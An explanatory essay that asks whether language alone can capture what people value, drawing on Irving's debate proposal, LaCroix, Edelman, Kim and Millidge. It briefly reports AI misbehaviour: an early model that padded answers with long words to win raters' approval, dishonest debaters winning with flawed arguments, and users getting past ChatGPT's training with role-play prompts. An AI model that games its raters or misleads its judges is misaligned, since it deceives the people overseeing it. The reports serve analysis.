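# Language as a privileged modality: can words alone capture what people care about?

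## What the claim says and what would make it false

Language modality chauvinism is a half-joking name for the view that language is enough to learn what people care about. A modality is a channel for receiving or expressing information, such as language, sight, smell or touch. Holders of the view expect speech and writing to reveal a person's values and preferences so fully that records of the person's behaviour, face or brain would add little. The question matters to AI developers because they want their systems to act on human wishes and teach the systems about those wishes largely through text. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued that if developers want to do what humans want, "we should ask them".

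Suppose a woman asks her brother to book somewhere quiet for her birthday dinner. He finds a quiet restaurant, but its bright strip lights spoil her evening. She didn't mention lighting in her request. She might have mentioned it if he had asked, or he might have guessed from a few restaurant reviews that it would matter to her. Or she may not know that the lights were the problem, and will tell her friends that the food was poor.

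Most requests leave out a great deal that listeners fill in without noticing. Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, gave Filan a starker example in a later interview. People thinking about how to get someone's mother out of a burning building imagine firefighters carrying her to safety, not an explosion that throws her corpse into the street, although that would also get her out. Pope argues that values shape which plans occur to people, as well as how they rank them. Asking people "which of these do you prefer?" shows how they rank the options, but it does much less to show which options they never considered.

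### Three versions of the claim

People who say that language is enough may mean different things. On the expressibility version, people could put anything they care about into words. On the existing-text version, they have already done so, in writing that is available to read. On the more modest tolerance version, text leaves some things out, but not enough to change any decision.

The expressibility version descends from the philosopher John Searle's principle of expressibility, proposed in *Speech Acts* (1969), that whatever a speaker can mean, she can say. Navarro-Reyes (2009), in *Can We Say What We Mean?*, stresses that Searle was claiming what is possible in principle, not what actual speakers can manage. If a speaker doesn't know the right word, she could learn more of her language, and if the language doesn't have one, its speakers could extend it. Searle regarded any limit on their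 doing so as "a contingent fact and not a necessary truth".

Navarro-Reyes also argues that no example could refute the principle. Anyone who offers a counterexample has to tell others which content nobody can express, and in doing so seems to express it. But people can indicate a thing without describing it, which weakens the argument. A woman can hold out a jar and say "this smell", and her listener will know which smell she means only once he has sniffed. If they agree to call it "blick", their language has gained a word and Searle's principle holds. Yet the word is no use to someone who has never smelled the jar, because he lacks grounding, the connection between words and the things or experiences they are about.

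Searle's principle is also too narrow to support a claim about values. It covers only what a speaker intends to convey, and the woman in the restaurant didn't intend to convey anything about lighting. Fraissler's *Thought Language Reasoning* discusses a broader reading, that a person can say whatever she can think. According to Navarro-Reyes, Searle needs something close to this for his philosophy of mind, which treats beliefs and desires as attitudes towards contents that a sentence can state. But unease under strip lights may never become a thought that a sentence can state. Navarro-Reyes also grants that a literal translation, even where one exists, loses the colouring of the original and any ambiguity or vagueness the speaker may have wanted.

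The existing-text version is easier to attack, because it concerns only what people have actually written. Something that everyone could say but nobody has written down would refute it. Smell is one likely gap, because most people could put their knowledge of most smells into words but haven't. Agüera y Arcas (2021), in *Do large language models understand us?*, concedes that most people have not mapped odours well with words. He attributes this to culture, since sommelier schools teach students to connect the flavours and odours of wine with language.

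Putting what people care about into words can also take work. Irving told Filan that writing full instructions for the people who rate an AI model's answers is in some sense "a research task". He advised going back and forth with the raters as many times as possible, and he expected the instructions to grow long as they took in edge cases. The raters' employers knew roughly what they wanted from the start, but had not yet written it down.

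A defender of the existing-text version also has to say whether the claim is about people in general or each person in particular. The second claim is far harder to support. Other people's restaurant reviews show that some diners hate bright rooms and others hate dim ones, but somebody still has to ask the sister, or watch her, to learn which kind of diner she is.

The tolerance version is weakest on omissions that nobody has noticed. Pope compared reproducing human values to copying a painting. A camera copies everything it records more accurately than a human can, but it doesn't record the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint. If one of those turns out to matter, the photograph fails completely on it, however exact the colours are. Pope was arguing about how to train AI systems, not against language as such, but the same difficulty applies to language because it is hard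 to say how large a gap is before anyone has found it.

In the same interview, Pope said one reason for confidence is that blind people lack an entire sense, yet in his view their values hardly differ from those of sighted people. He offered this as a general observation, without measurements. Blind people still have hearing, touch and a body, so the observation suggests that values can survive the loss of one sense, but we can't infer from it what would survive if only words were left.

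The three versions differ in strength. If existing text already holds everything that matters, then people can put what matters into words, and nothing outside the text would change a decision. The expressibility version implies neither of the others, because it could be true even if nobody had written anything useful.

### The formal version

Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, allows a more exact statement. Let V stand for what a person cares about. Let L stand for linguistic data, meaning what people say, sign or write in ordinary language. Let X stand for non-linguistic data: records of what people do, perceive or undergo that do not depend on their describing it, such as choices, facial movements or brain activity. Language suffices when

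I(V; X | L) = 0.

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information between V and X given L. It measures how much an observer who already knows the linguistic data would learn about V, on average, by looking at the non-linguistic data as well. Written out, it is a difference between two uncertainties:

I(V; X | L) = H(V | L) − H(V | L, X).

Here H is entropy, a measure of average uncertainty. H(V | L) is the uncertainty about V that remains once the observer knows L, and H(V | L, X) is what remains once she knows both L and X. The difference is never negative. It is zero exactly when learning X would never give her reason to change the beliefs about V that she formed from L.

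The equation can hold even when H(V | L) is large. If a wish leaves no trace in a person's words or behaviour, neither kind of data reveals it, and language still "suffices" in this sense. The claim is relative to a particular X, and it becomes harder to satisfy as X becomes richer. If X were a complete record of a person's brain that settled what she cares about, H(V | L, X) would be zero. The expression would then reduce to H(V | L), and language would suffice only if words left no uncertainty about V.

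So a critic also cannot refute the claim just by showing that faces, purchases or brain scans predict what people want. A cook can learn a good deal from a guest's grimace, but perhaps nothing more if the guest has already said that the soup is too salty. The critic has to show that such data have incremental validity, meaning that adding them to people's words improves the prediction. Sometimes other data improve a prediction more when added to words than they would alone. If a customer says "I'll have that one", the baker doesn't know which cake she means, and if she only points, she might just want to know the price. If she does both, he knows which cake she wants to buy.

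Exact equality is a severe standard, and almost any useful measurement will miss it by a little. The tolerance version therefore looks at decisions. Let U(a, V) be how well an action a serves someone who cares about V. A decision-maker who knows L picks the action with the highest expected U, and one who knows both L and X does the same with more to go on. The gain from the extra data is

G = E[max over a of E(U(a, V) | L, X)] − E[max over a of E(U(a, V) | L)],

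where E means the expected value, or long-run average. Language suffices within a tolerance ε if G is smaller than ε. The gain cannot be negative, since a decision-maker is free to ignore X, and if the conditional mutual information is zero then so is G. The reverse does not hold. The brother might learn from his sister's face that she likes candles better than lamps and still book the same restaurant.

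When U ranges from 0 to 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that G cannot exceed the square root of half the conditional mutual information, measured with natural logarithms. Data that carry almost no extra information can therefore bring only a limited gain. But the limit rises in proportion to the range of U, so when a bad decision could kill someone, even a little extra information may be worth collecting.

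The mathematics does not specify who sets ε or which people the average covers. Somebody has to state the tolerance ε in advance, or a defender of language can excuse any failure after the fact. The average matters because G could be tiny across a population but large for a few people, most obviously those who cannot speak.

### Sufficient is different from necessary

Some arguments for the importance of language support a different claim, that language is necessary. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust value alignment, which means making the objectives of AI systems match human values, requires linguistic communication. Part of his evidence comes from child-rearing. Children have human-level intelligence, may have different values from their parents, and are only partly under their parents' control, yet human societies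 pass on their norms. Language helps because speakers can combine words to state their goals as specifically as they like, and because it conveys much more about thoughts and desires than gaze, gesture or behaviour do. LaCroix allows that simple signals are enough to align simple values, and his fallback claim is that language is at least highly valuable for alignment.

All of this could be true and language could still be insufficient, because even the richest channel may leave something out. Parents also feed their children, hold them and show them how things are done, so the example can't show what words would have achieved alone. In the notation above, words add something to the non-linguistic data when I(V; L | X) > 0. Words are sufficient when I(V; X | L) = 0, meaning that the non-linguistic data add nothing to the words. The customer at the bakery needs both speech and pointing to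 make herself understood. When a guest says she is full and pushes her plate away, either the words or the gesture would be enough.

LaCroix's necessary condition also involves communication, in which one party can ask the other what she meant. That isn't possible with a fixed archive of text. He notes that people with common ground can commit to a joint plan without complex language, but need richer words and structures as that common ground shrinks. A brother can work from his sister's request for "somewhere quiet" because he has known her all her life, while a stranger would need a longer request.

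### Two traps

A brain scan can be written as a series of numbers and a shopping history as a list, so a computer can store both as text. Pope described to Filan how GPT-3, an early text-trained model from OpenAI, could learn to classify images from a few examples once the images were converted into language tokens, the small units of text it processes. If such conversions count as language, the sufficiency claim becomes true by definition. L then contains X, so X adds nothing to L, and the conditional mutual information is zero whatever people are like.

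The claim has content only if linguistic data are what people say, sign or write in ordinary language. Some items lie close to that line:

- A diary entry that reads "I was cold all evening" is linguistic. A thermometer log is not, whatever the format of the file.
- A nurse's note that a patient winced is linguistic even though the patient said nothing. The nurse chose what to notice and how to describe it, and a video of the same moment would contain more.
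- A tick beside "very satisfied" is an answer to a question in words, so it belongs with language.
- Tone of voice is harder to place. It accompanies speech and disappears from a transcript, so a study that uses transcripts as its linguistic data should treat the sound recording as something extra.

A critic can also skew the definition of language. If only unprompted remarks counted, the claim would fail because the sister never mentioned the lights, though a single follow-up question might have led her to do so.

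The other trap is in how V is measured. Nobody can directly observe what a person cares about, so researchers score their predictions against a stand-in for V, called a criterion. A spoken or written criterion favours language. Suppose a team interviews people and then checks how well the interviews predict their answers to a questionnaire. Both consist of the same person's words, so they share her vocabulary, her wish to make a good impression and her blind spots. If strip lights spoil her dinner but she blames the food, she will complain about the food in both the interview and the questionnaire, and the prediction will look accurate. A video of the dinner could show her squinting at the lights, but it would not raise the score.

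A behavioural criterion biases the test the other way. Past purchases predict later ones partly because both reflect habit, and a person may want to break the habit. Filan raised the case of someone who keeps Oreos out of reach because he knows he would eat them and does not want to. What he eats when a packet is open would suggest that he values Oreos, while his own account would suggest that he values his health. Pope's explanation is that different values become active in different situations, one when he sees the biscuit and another when he reflects calmly. On that view, neither his behaviour nor his account is simply wrong, and a researcher who picks one as the criterion has already favoured one of his values over the other.

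Pope uses endorsement, by the person and by those around her, to separate values from other habits of thought. But researchers usually find out what people endorse by asking them, so a test that counts only the preferences people endorse on reflection would usually still rely on what they say. A fair test needs at least one measure that does not consist of speech or writing, such as which of two options people stay with after living with both. It should also report the result for each criterion separately, because language may predict what people say about their values much better than it predicts what they do.

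### Where the label comes from

The charge of chauvinism was originally made against the opposite view. In a 2021 essay, Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, used the heading "Modality chauvinism" for a criticism of people who think a concept isn't real without a particular sense, so that a blind person could not understand red. He drew on the experience of blind and deafblind people to argue that brains learn from whatever channels they have. A shorter version, published in the journal *Daedalus* under the essay's title (Agüera y Arcas, 2022), kept a passage on the deafblind writer Helen Keller but dropped the heading above it.

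The phrase "language modality chauvinist" turns the accusation of chauvinism on those who favour language. It is unclear who first used it this way, and it appears in neither of Filan's interviews, with Irving or with Pope, although both discuss the ideas behind it. The reversal has some merit. If no single sense is essential, it does not follow that a person could do without all of them, let alone that words could replace them. But chauvinism means favouring one modality without good reason, so anyone who uses the label as an argument assumes that no good reason exists. If non-linguistic data added almost nothing, efficiency would be a good reason to rely on language.

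Linguists use "modality" differently, to mean the medium in which language appears. The chapter *Linguistic data in morphosyntax* lists four: spoken, signed, tactile and graphemic (which covers writing). In *Ideologies of Modality*, Kusters studies "modality hierarchies", in which people rank some of these media above others, in settings that include the family life and schooling of deaf and deafblind people. Such rankings reflect a prejudice between forms of language. The sufficiency claim compares language as a whole with everything else, and signed sentences count as linguistic data just as spoken ones do.

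## Geoffrey Irving's case for aligning AI through language

Irving began working with language because he needed it to test methods for keeping AI systems safe. He, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were designing these methods at OpenAI, at first with thought experiments and small mathematical models. Some of the methods required people and machines to talk a problem through, so the three could test them properly only on systems that used language.

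Irving told Filan in 2022 that developers should ask people what they want, on the premise that humans communicate their ideas through language. He added that developers should use language to discuss the subtleties of each task, including what people should want from it. A man who asks an assistant to cut the cost of his mother's care may not have considered which cuts he would be ashamed of, and a conversation gives him a chance to do so.

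The argument shows that asking people what they want is sensible, but not that it is enough. People can express wishes in language without expressing all of them that way, so an opponent could accept every step of the argument and still want to observe what people do.

Filan pointed out that much of Irving's work seemed to do the reverse, using human preferences to improve language models. Irving claimed in reply that developers will want to use language to align any system, whatever it does. Safety work on a robot arm therefore has two parts, language and robotics, and safety work in general needs "language plus X". (X here is the system's field of work, whereas in the formulas above it was non-linguistic data.) If that field is itself language, as it is for a question-answering system, researchers have fewer problems to solve.

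Irving's argument is advice about where to start. He was already involved with multimodal models such as Flamingo, a DeepMind model that takes in images as well as text, and he expected to align them with a combination of language and other methods. So he did not claim that language suffices for everything, but he also did not say that he would need non-linguistic data about people. A system that describes photographs needs photographs as input, but its developers could still learn which descriptions people like from words alone.

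Irving has also made a bolder, separate claim about AI's abilities. In August 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interview podcast, that in 2019 he had written a document called "Language is enough to get to AGI", where AGI means AI with general abilities at a human level. He thought that internet text contains good and bad ways of reasoning, and that training with rewards could pick out and strengthen the good ones. But a machine could learn to reason that way and still not know what a particular person wants.

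### Answers people endorse after reflection

Irving told Filan that he wanted answers "we endorse after reflection", rather than whatever people say first. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he linked this to reflective equilibrium, the philosophers' term for the views a person would hold after thinking for a very long time, weighing every counterargument and removing inconsistencies. Nobody has the time to do this, so he and his colleagues proposed debate as a substitute. Two AI systems give rival answers to a question and take turns defending them in short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Ideally, the debaters point out the flaws that the judge would have found alone with unlimited time.

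One of Irving's examples shows the appeal of aligning AI through language. Researchers had answered job advertisements with pairs of CVs that were identical except for the name, one white-sounding and one black-sounding, and employers called back the "white" applicants significantly more often. Irving imagined a system that warns whoever reads a CV to ignore the name and concentrate on education or experience. An employer who heeded the warning might reach a judgement she could stand by, whereas a machine that learned employers' wishes from their callbacks would learn the bias too. But the researchers had found the bias by counting callbacks. Few employers would have mentioned it in an interview, and some may not have known about it. The example therefore supports using behaviour to discover a bias as well as using words to correct it.

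The target favours language because nearly everything in the procedure happens in words, including the question, the reasons, the objections and the verdict. In Clearer Thinking's *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024), a podcast interview, Irving suggested that the people who rate a model's answers might write out their reasoning, discuss it with the model and hear possible flaws in the answer. His interviewer raised the example of people who scroll through social media for longer than they wanted and regret it, which is much like the Oreo case. Irving's target gives more weight to what these people say on reflection than to how long they scrolled.

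Whether this supports the sufficiency claim or merely assumes it depends on how the verdict relates to what a person cares about. Suppose what she cares about is defined as what she would say at the end of such a conversation. Then a record of the conversation contains V, so H(V | L) is zero and no video or brain scan could add anything. No experiment could count against the sufficiency claim, because it would be true by definition. Even then, the text she had written before the conversation would not suffice.

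If her verdict is instead evidence of something else, such as which flat she would be content to live in, then she could be wrong, and we would need a criterion other than her own words to find out. On this reading, Irving's target does give a reason to rely on language if reflection makes people's statements more accurate. That is an empirical assumption, and it doesn't follow from the fact that people reflect in words.

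Some of Irving's qualifications fit the second reading better. He told Clearer Thinking that reflection does not mean stripping away emotion or intuition, and that a person may think for a while and decide that her first intuition was right. The sister in the restaurant might hear every argument for bright rooms and still dislike them. She would report her dislike in words, but the arguments would not have produced it.

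In 2019 Irving also said that people should judge as if they knew everything relevant to the question. Some of that knowledge may come only from experience. A man thinking of moving to the Arctic could read about the polar night for months, and a week there in December might still change his mind. He could state his decision in words before or after the trip, but the decision itself might depend on having gone.

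### Reasons that people supply afterwards

Reflection in words is less reliable if the reasons people give are not their actual reasons. Irving accepted this possibility from the start, telling the Future of Life Institute that he expected anyone with a better way of making a decision to be able to explain it to him, but that the explanation might be a rationalisation. By 2024 he was saying that mathematicians guess their way to a result without putting their thoughts into language, then write the proof to check it. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that he often guesses an answer "via crazy heuristics" and then starts talking as if he had reasoned it out. He gave the example of ducking under a branch on a hike, when he acts by reflex and his brain adds a tidy story later.

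In mathematics this does little harm, because a reader can check a proof regardless of how its author found it. A person's account of her own preferences is harder to check. Suppose a woman says she left her flat because of the rent, when she actually left because of the neighbours' noise. The rent really was high, so a debater could challenge her account only with outside evidence, such as a record of how badly she slept. Asking people for reasons may also change what they choose, as experiments in a later section suggest.

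Arguments in words can mislead people even on questions with factual answers. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, ran experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument whose flaw neither side could locate. Irving said in 2026 that the field still had no good solution to this problem. An early OpenAI model exploited a simpler weakness, people's preference for long answers. It used every word its limit allowed and then chose longer words, and raters took the result for intelligence. In both cases, people judging text approved something they would probably have rejected if they had understood it better.

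Irving responds by setting a more modest goal. He called the definition of reflection "mushy" and said he would go only a little way towards reflective equilibrium, because long chains of reasoning are hard to check. He would also prefer not to need full knowledge of human values. An assistant that helps someone open a bank account could list each step, predict whether she would approve, and act by itself only when it was confident that she would. It would need to know only how she feels about the next step. When an assistant's rules conflict, it could decline to answer. This approach comes closest to the tolerance version of the claim, since a cautious system can miss much of what people care about and still do little harm.

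### LaCroix and private information

Irving took it for granted that every aligned system will need language. LaCroix argues for that premise in a paper published in *Philosophical Studies* in December 2024. He starts from the principal-agent problem, which economists study when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent. He argues that aligning an AI system is a problem of this kind, with a person as principal and the system as agent.

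His next premise is that such problems come more from information the parties don't share than from conflicting goals. In the standard economic model, if the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that makes even an agent with opposed goals do exactly what she wants. So conflicting goals are not enough to cause a failure, and a failure can also happen without them. LaCroix imagines a game in which the principal picks a number and both players win if the agent guesses it. Their goals agree perfectly, but the agent will probably guess wrong.

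More complicated gaps in information, LaCroix adds, need a more flexible means of closing them, and he thinks only language is flexible enough.

The guessing game also shows why the argument establishes at most that language is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Language can close a gap in knowledge only when one party knows what the other doesn't. The principal can prevent the failure by saying the number because she knows it, but the woman in the strip-lit restaurant can't tell her brother that the lights are the trouble if she doesn't know it herself.

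LaCroix says, roughly, that language obviously does not guarantee alignment, and he leaves open whether any set of abilities would. Part of the reason is that an agent may act where the principal cannot see. A builder can say he insulated a wall, but the owner has to look behind the plaster to be sure. A modality chauvinist could accept this, however, because it concerns control over the agent, and words might convey everything the owner wants without making the builder do it.

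LaCroix also argues against learning values from behaviour alone. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes what someone does and infers goals that would explain it. Many different goals can explain the same actions, and the method usually assumes, falsely, that people pursue their goals in the best possible way. A man who always takes the stairs may like the exercise or fear lifts, and asking him is quicker than watching him for a month. But this shows only that words add to what we can learn from behaviour. If the man says he likes the exercise but takes the escalator wherever there is one, we learn something from his choices that he didn't tell us.

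### Is plain text too vague?

Joe Edelman, of the Meaning Alignment Institute, objects to the usual way developers write values down, which Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call "values-as-text" in *Full-Stack Alignment*. Developers describe the behaviour they want in prompts, specifications or "constitutions" and leave a language model to interpret them, without any account of what a value is. The format does not distinguish a lasting value from a political slogan or a passing taste. Vague principles also fail in new settings, as in their example of an AI moderator that bans members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

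In *Joe Edelman on Full-Stack AI Alignment*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Edelman complained that the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, used words such as "harmless" without defining them. People disagree about which speech is harmful, so cultural pressure can settle what the word means to the model. Rutt replied that language is open-ended and a writer can add as much detail as she likes. Edelman largely agreed, saying he isn't against text but wants a theory of values for working out how much people need to say. On one such theory, a value is a pattern in what someone attends to when making a certain kind of choice, such as the qualities a manager looks for whenever she hires.

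A manager could describe that pattern in ordinary sentences. Edelman is therefore objecting to loose text rather than structured text, and his objection doesn't contradict the sufficiency claim. He is more critical of choice data. Edelman and colleagues note that when someone puts career before relationships, the choice looks the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. Edelman wants institutions to ask people why they made their choices, which is close to Irving's advice.

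He also reports that people who start a chatbot conversation by declaring that abortion is murder give a very different account of what matters to them within five to eight minutes. This suggests that an opening statement can be a poor guide to what someone cares about and that follow-up questions help. But without a measure outside the conversation, nobody can tell whether the chatbot uncovered those concerns or prompted them.

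One part of Edelman's programme does draw on behaviour. A co-author has modelled how a machine could infer social norms by noticing when people set their own goals aside, for instance to hold a door open. A robot visiting a German sauna for the first time might learn the rules by watching the bathers. This would be useful where the rules are unwritten, although the bathers could probably explain most of them if asked.

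Developers have continued to rely on text. In 2024 Irving told Clearer Thinking that, as sets of rules grew, machines could pick out the relevant ones for each case. By August 2026 he was describing Anthropic as relying mainly on explanation, with a handful of hard rules, and OpenAI as using many more rules. Both approaches put less weight on a single word such as "harmless", though a longer text does not by itself make clear to a model which sentences state values and which state tastes.

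### Values without a shared word

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a different difficulty in *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), asking an audience to imagine two people from different cultures trying to align their values. Kim gave the example of *jeong*, a Korean value. It is an attachment stronger than liking and weaker than love, never romantic and slow to grow. Listeners can follow that definition, but Kim argued that they would need to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand the value properly. Humans and machines share even less than two human cultures do, so people may care about things for which machines have no vocabulary.

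*Jeong* is weak evidence that words can't capture what people care about, since Korean has a word for it and Kim conveyed the outline in a few sentences. Other text may supply the background those sentences left out. Someone who has never felt *jeong* might still lack something after reading all of it, but the example doesn't show whether she would misjudge what a Korean friend wants as a result.

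Kim concedes much of the point in later work. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) grant that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, although the description could be long and cumbersome. They object to that length because people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats or courthouses. They propose coining new words that humans and machines can share, and tested the idea by teaching a language model one word for the length of its answers and another for their diversity.

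The model learned the words from preference data, which mark some responses as better than others. Such data indicate a meaning without stating it, much as the woman with the jar pointed to a smell. But length and diversity are easy to describe, so the test does not show that examples can convey a value that descriptions miss.

Chess offers better evidence that examples can partly replace words. In the 2023 talk, Kim described an attempt to teach top grandmasters new ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. The players first chose moves in a set of positions. They then saw what AlphaZero would have played, with no explanation, and tried new positions. All of them improved, some significantly, though none mastered every idea. Chess ideas are not values, however, and no group received a verbal explanation for comparison, so words might have worked as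 well or better.

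## Beren Millidge's theory that human values are made of words

LaCroix argued that people need language to bring their values into line with one another. In *The Computational Anatomy of Human Values* (2023), Beren Millidge, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, goes further and argues that most of the values worth teaching to an AI system are themselves linguistic. In his view, someone who values justice values a concept that she learned mainly from other people's speech and writing and that consists largely of its associations with other words. A machine that learned from the same words could then acquire the same concept. Millidge calls the account speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects, but he believes its central point.

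Millidge wants to explain why people behave so unlike machines that maximise a fixed score. People often don't know what they want, they act against values they profess, and sometimes a conversation or a book changes their values. He thinks all this follows from the way the brain learns.

### How a girl becomes a patriot

Patriotism is a good example for following the theory because no one is born with it. A four-year-old girl has evolved circuits that reward eating and warmth and punish pain. Cells deep in her brain release dopamine, which signals reward, and structures called the basal ganglia make her more likely to repeat what she has just done, without any planning. None of these circuits can detect a country, but her grandfather beams when she sings the national anthem, so she sings it again.

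Millidge took much of this stage from shard theory, which Quintin Pope developed with Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives a similar example. A person sees a friend smile, the brain registers a reward, and the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke, grow stronger in similar situations. Pope and Turner call these learned influences "shards" and identify them with human values. Millidge thinks the important shards are habits of thought rather than of behaviour, and that innate rewards explain only part of what adults do. Once a person has food and shelter, strong innate rewards become rare and don't determine most of how she spends her day.

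Meanwhile, most of the girl's cortex, the brain's outer layer, is learning to predict what she will see and hear next. Millidge compares its language regions to a language model, an AI system that learns by predicting text. To predict what adults will say about their country, she has to learn that the word "patriotism" turns up with "home", "sacrifice" and "the fallen". Each concept gets a position on a kind of map, close to the concepts that usually accompany it. Adults talk about values constantly, judge one another by them and drill them into children, so patriotism soon has a clear place on the map. By the age of ten, she can predict which remarks her teacher will call unpatriotic, whether or not she cares about patriotism herself.

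The concept also acquires valence, a positive or negative feeling. Praise and scolding supply some of it. The rest comes from neighbouring concepts, because the brain's estimates of reward carry over from one concept to those nearby, and "good" and "brave" already feel good. Millidge gives no formula, but a simple one shows the effect. Let a and b be the positions of two concepts, and suppose the brain estimates the worth of a concept at position c as a weighted sum of its coordinates, r(c) = w · c. Then

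|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖a − b‖.

The left-hand side is the difference in how she feels about the two concepts, and ‖a − b‖ is the distance between them. If the weights w stay the same and the concepts move closer together, the largest possible difference in feeling shrinks.

If the politicians in a patriot's town always praise the nation and the local coal mine in the same speech, she will warm to coal, though a patriot could just as well want to close the mine. Millidge describes valence as "bleeding" between concepts, and uses the idea to explain why people's opinions on unrelated issues follow party lines and why repetition works as propaganda. He doesn't think this bleeding is simply a mistake, because nobody has time to judge everything separately on its merits.

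At twenty she hears that a river has flooded towns on the other side of the country. She has no habit for this, so she deliberates. Millidge compares the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that handles planning, to a controller that writes prompts for a language model. Her prompt is the question "What should I do for my country?", and she uses what she has learned about the world to form a plan that fits those words. She doesn't have to work through the consequences of every option, which people do slowly and badly.

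Acting on the plan also changes her. The cortex sends signals to the dopamine cells, so an idea can serve as a reward. She may feel proud while she fills sandbags in the rain, and the pride trains her to think the same way next time. Some of these habits outlast the beliefs behind them, so at fifty she may have stopped believing in nations but still wince when someone boos the anthem.

The theory is attractive mainly because it explains how people come to care about things that no sense organ could detect. One reader told Millidge that humans can pursue a goal single-mindedly, and gave the example of humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Millidge replied that the example supported his point, because the reader cared about an abstract idea that exists only in words and that nobody's reward circuits respond to.

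There is less evidence for the details. Millidge mentions studies in which the brain's language regions represented language much as AI models do, but those studies are about how both process sentences, not where people's values lie. He also doesn't suppose that people learn from text alone. The girl's picture of the world draws on all her senses, and she learned patriotism from flags and brass bands as well as from speeches.

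### Knowing a value and being moved by it

If Millidge is right, a language model that learns the same associations from text has learned most of the content of human values. But he writes that a system must form concepts close to people's own, that training must also make it pursue them, and that the result must withstand pressure from the system itself or an outsider. He expected the concepts to come almost automatically as models grew, and in 2023 he already credited GPT-4 with sophisticated knowledge of human values. He was least certain about whether training with rewards makes a system pursue the concepts it has.

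His early evidence on that point was mixed. In early 2023, ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not one about Donald Trump. Millidge doubted that OpenAI's raters had scored such songs, and guessed that the model had extended approval and disapproval from some concepts to related ones, much as people do. But users could also get round its training with convoluted role-play prompts.

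People, too, can know a value without being moved by it. A historian of nationalism may predict what will offend a patriot better than the patriot could, yet feel nothing at the sight of a flag. In the formula above, the historian and the patriot have similar positions for the concept but different weights. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala makes the weights part of the definition by treating values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, its estimate of how much reward to expect. By that definition, the historian has a concept of patriotism but doesn't hold it as a value.

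Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's innate reward circuits, made a similar distinction in an exchange in *All of beren's Comments + Replies*. Millidge had suggested that a person in effect has two value functions, one of which works with language and concepts. Byrnes wanted to call only the other one the actual value function. He said the linguistic one was a learned concept of a value function, or of something like pleasure or satisfaction.

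The distinction matters less for a system that only has to serve people. The brother who books the restaurant needs to know that his sister hates strip lights and to want her to enjoy the evening, but he doesn't need to hate the lights himself. No amount of text or brain data about her would make him want that for her. So if an AI system understands people's values but ignores them, the fault is in its training, and the failure doesn't show that words left something out.

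The weights are a bigger problem, because text from a whole culture may show how patriotism relates to duty and sacrifice without showing how much each person cares about them. Two sisters can grow up with the same songs and schoolbooks, and one may enlist while the other emigrates. Millidge observes that people often act against the values they profess, which is a reason to watch what each sister does as well as ask her. His theory therefore supports the claim that existing text is enough to capture what people in general care about, but gives little support to the harder claim about each person.

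In any case, Millidge would rather AI systems followed the values people profess. Millidge writes that innate drives contradict the values in literature about as often as they agree with them, and that an AI system does not need those drives, so it can be "as we say, not as we do". This goal is reasonable, but like Irving's, it sets a criterion that favours language.

### Drives, bodies and instincts

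Millidge also posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Byrnes and Jan Kulveit replied there in April 2023. Kulveit co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, and Filan (2024) later interviewed him in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Byrnes and Kulveit both welcomed Millidge's project but thought he gave language too large a role.

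They both denied that innate rewards matter little once people have food and shelter. Kulveit argued that evolution also had to make people want things like reproduction, probably through drives such as seeking status, and that these drives remain active. Byrnes put impressing one's friends in the same category as eating when hungry. If they are right, the young woman with the sandbags may want her neighbours' admiration as directly as she wants food.

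Millidge accepted that status is rewarding in itself, but replied that the drive for status works through concepts from the surrounding culture. People win status by living up to whatever their community values, so the same drive could lead one person to give money away and another to show it off. This reply is good but incomplete. If we know that a woman wants admiration, we can predict little about what she will do until we know what her friends admire, which they can tell us. But how badly she wants admiration is a separate fact, and she may be unable to judge it or reluctant to admit it.

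Byrnes allowed that a value can motivate someone without depending entirely on the drive that produced it. He thinks social drives and his circumstances first led him to value integrity, but he now feels some pull towards it even when he knows nobody would catch him violating it. So he and Millidge agree that abstract concepts can motivate people, but disagree about how much of the motivation still comes from innate drives.

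Kulveit's deeper objection was that evolutionarily older processes in the body still supply reward in modern adults, and he doubted that human values are mainly linguistic. His earlier post *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) describes how this might work. When someone sees a lion, for example, her body releases chemicals, and her brain senses the change and turns it into an emotion. Kulveit guesses that genes use such bodily responses to insert reward into the whole system. Most of this happens outside awareness, while the conscious part of the mind handles dealings with other people and rationalises the person's actions. An AI system that learned only from the conscious part might pick up social norms, or ideas that are good at spreading, and miss much of what people want. Kulveit presents this as a best guess and says he has no formal training in cognitive neuroscience.

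Millidge's reply did not discuss the body separately, but it did address Kulveit's related complaint that verbal values can hijack a deeper feeling. For example, a movement might tell compassionate people that the best way to care is to recruit for the movement. Millidge agreed that this happens, but he wasn't sure it was bad. He said that any goal that comes from outside has to draw on some motive a person already has.

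A separate essay, *EA's brain over body bias and the embodied value problem*, argues that the body has thousands of adaptations that the brain doesn't model and can't articulate, since otherwise people would have worked out endocrinology and immunology centuries earlier. But this shows only that people can't describe how their bodies work. A man with a fever can say that he feels dreadful and wants to get better without knowing any immunology. The argument is stronger where the body changes what someone wants without their noticing. For example, a woman who has slept badly might turn down an invitation and conclude that she dislikes the host.

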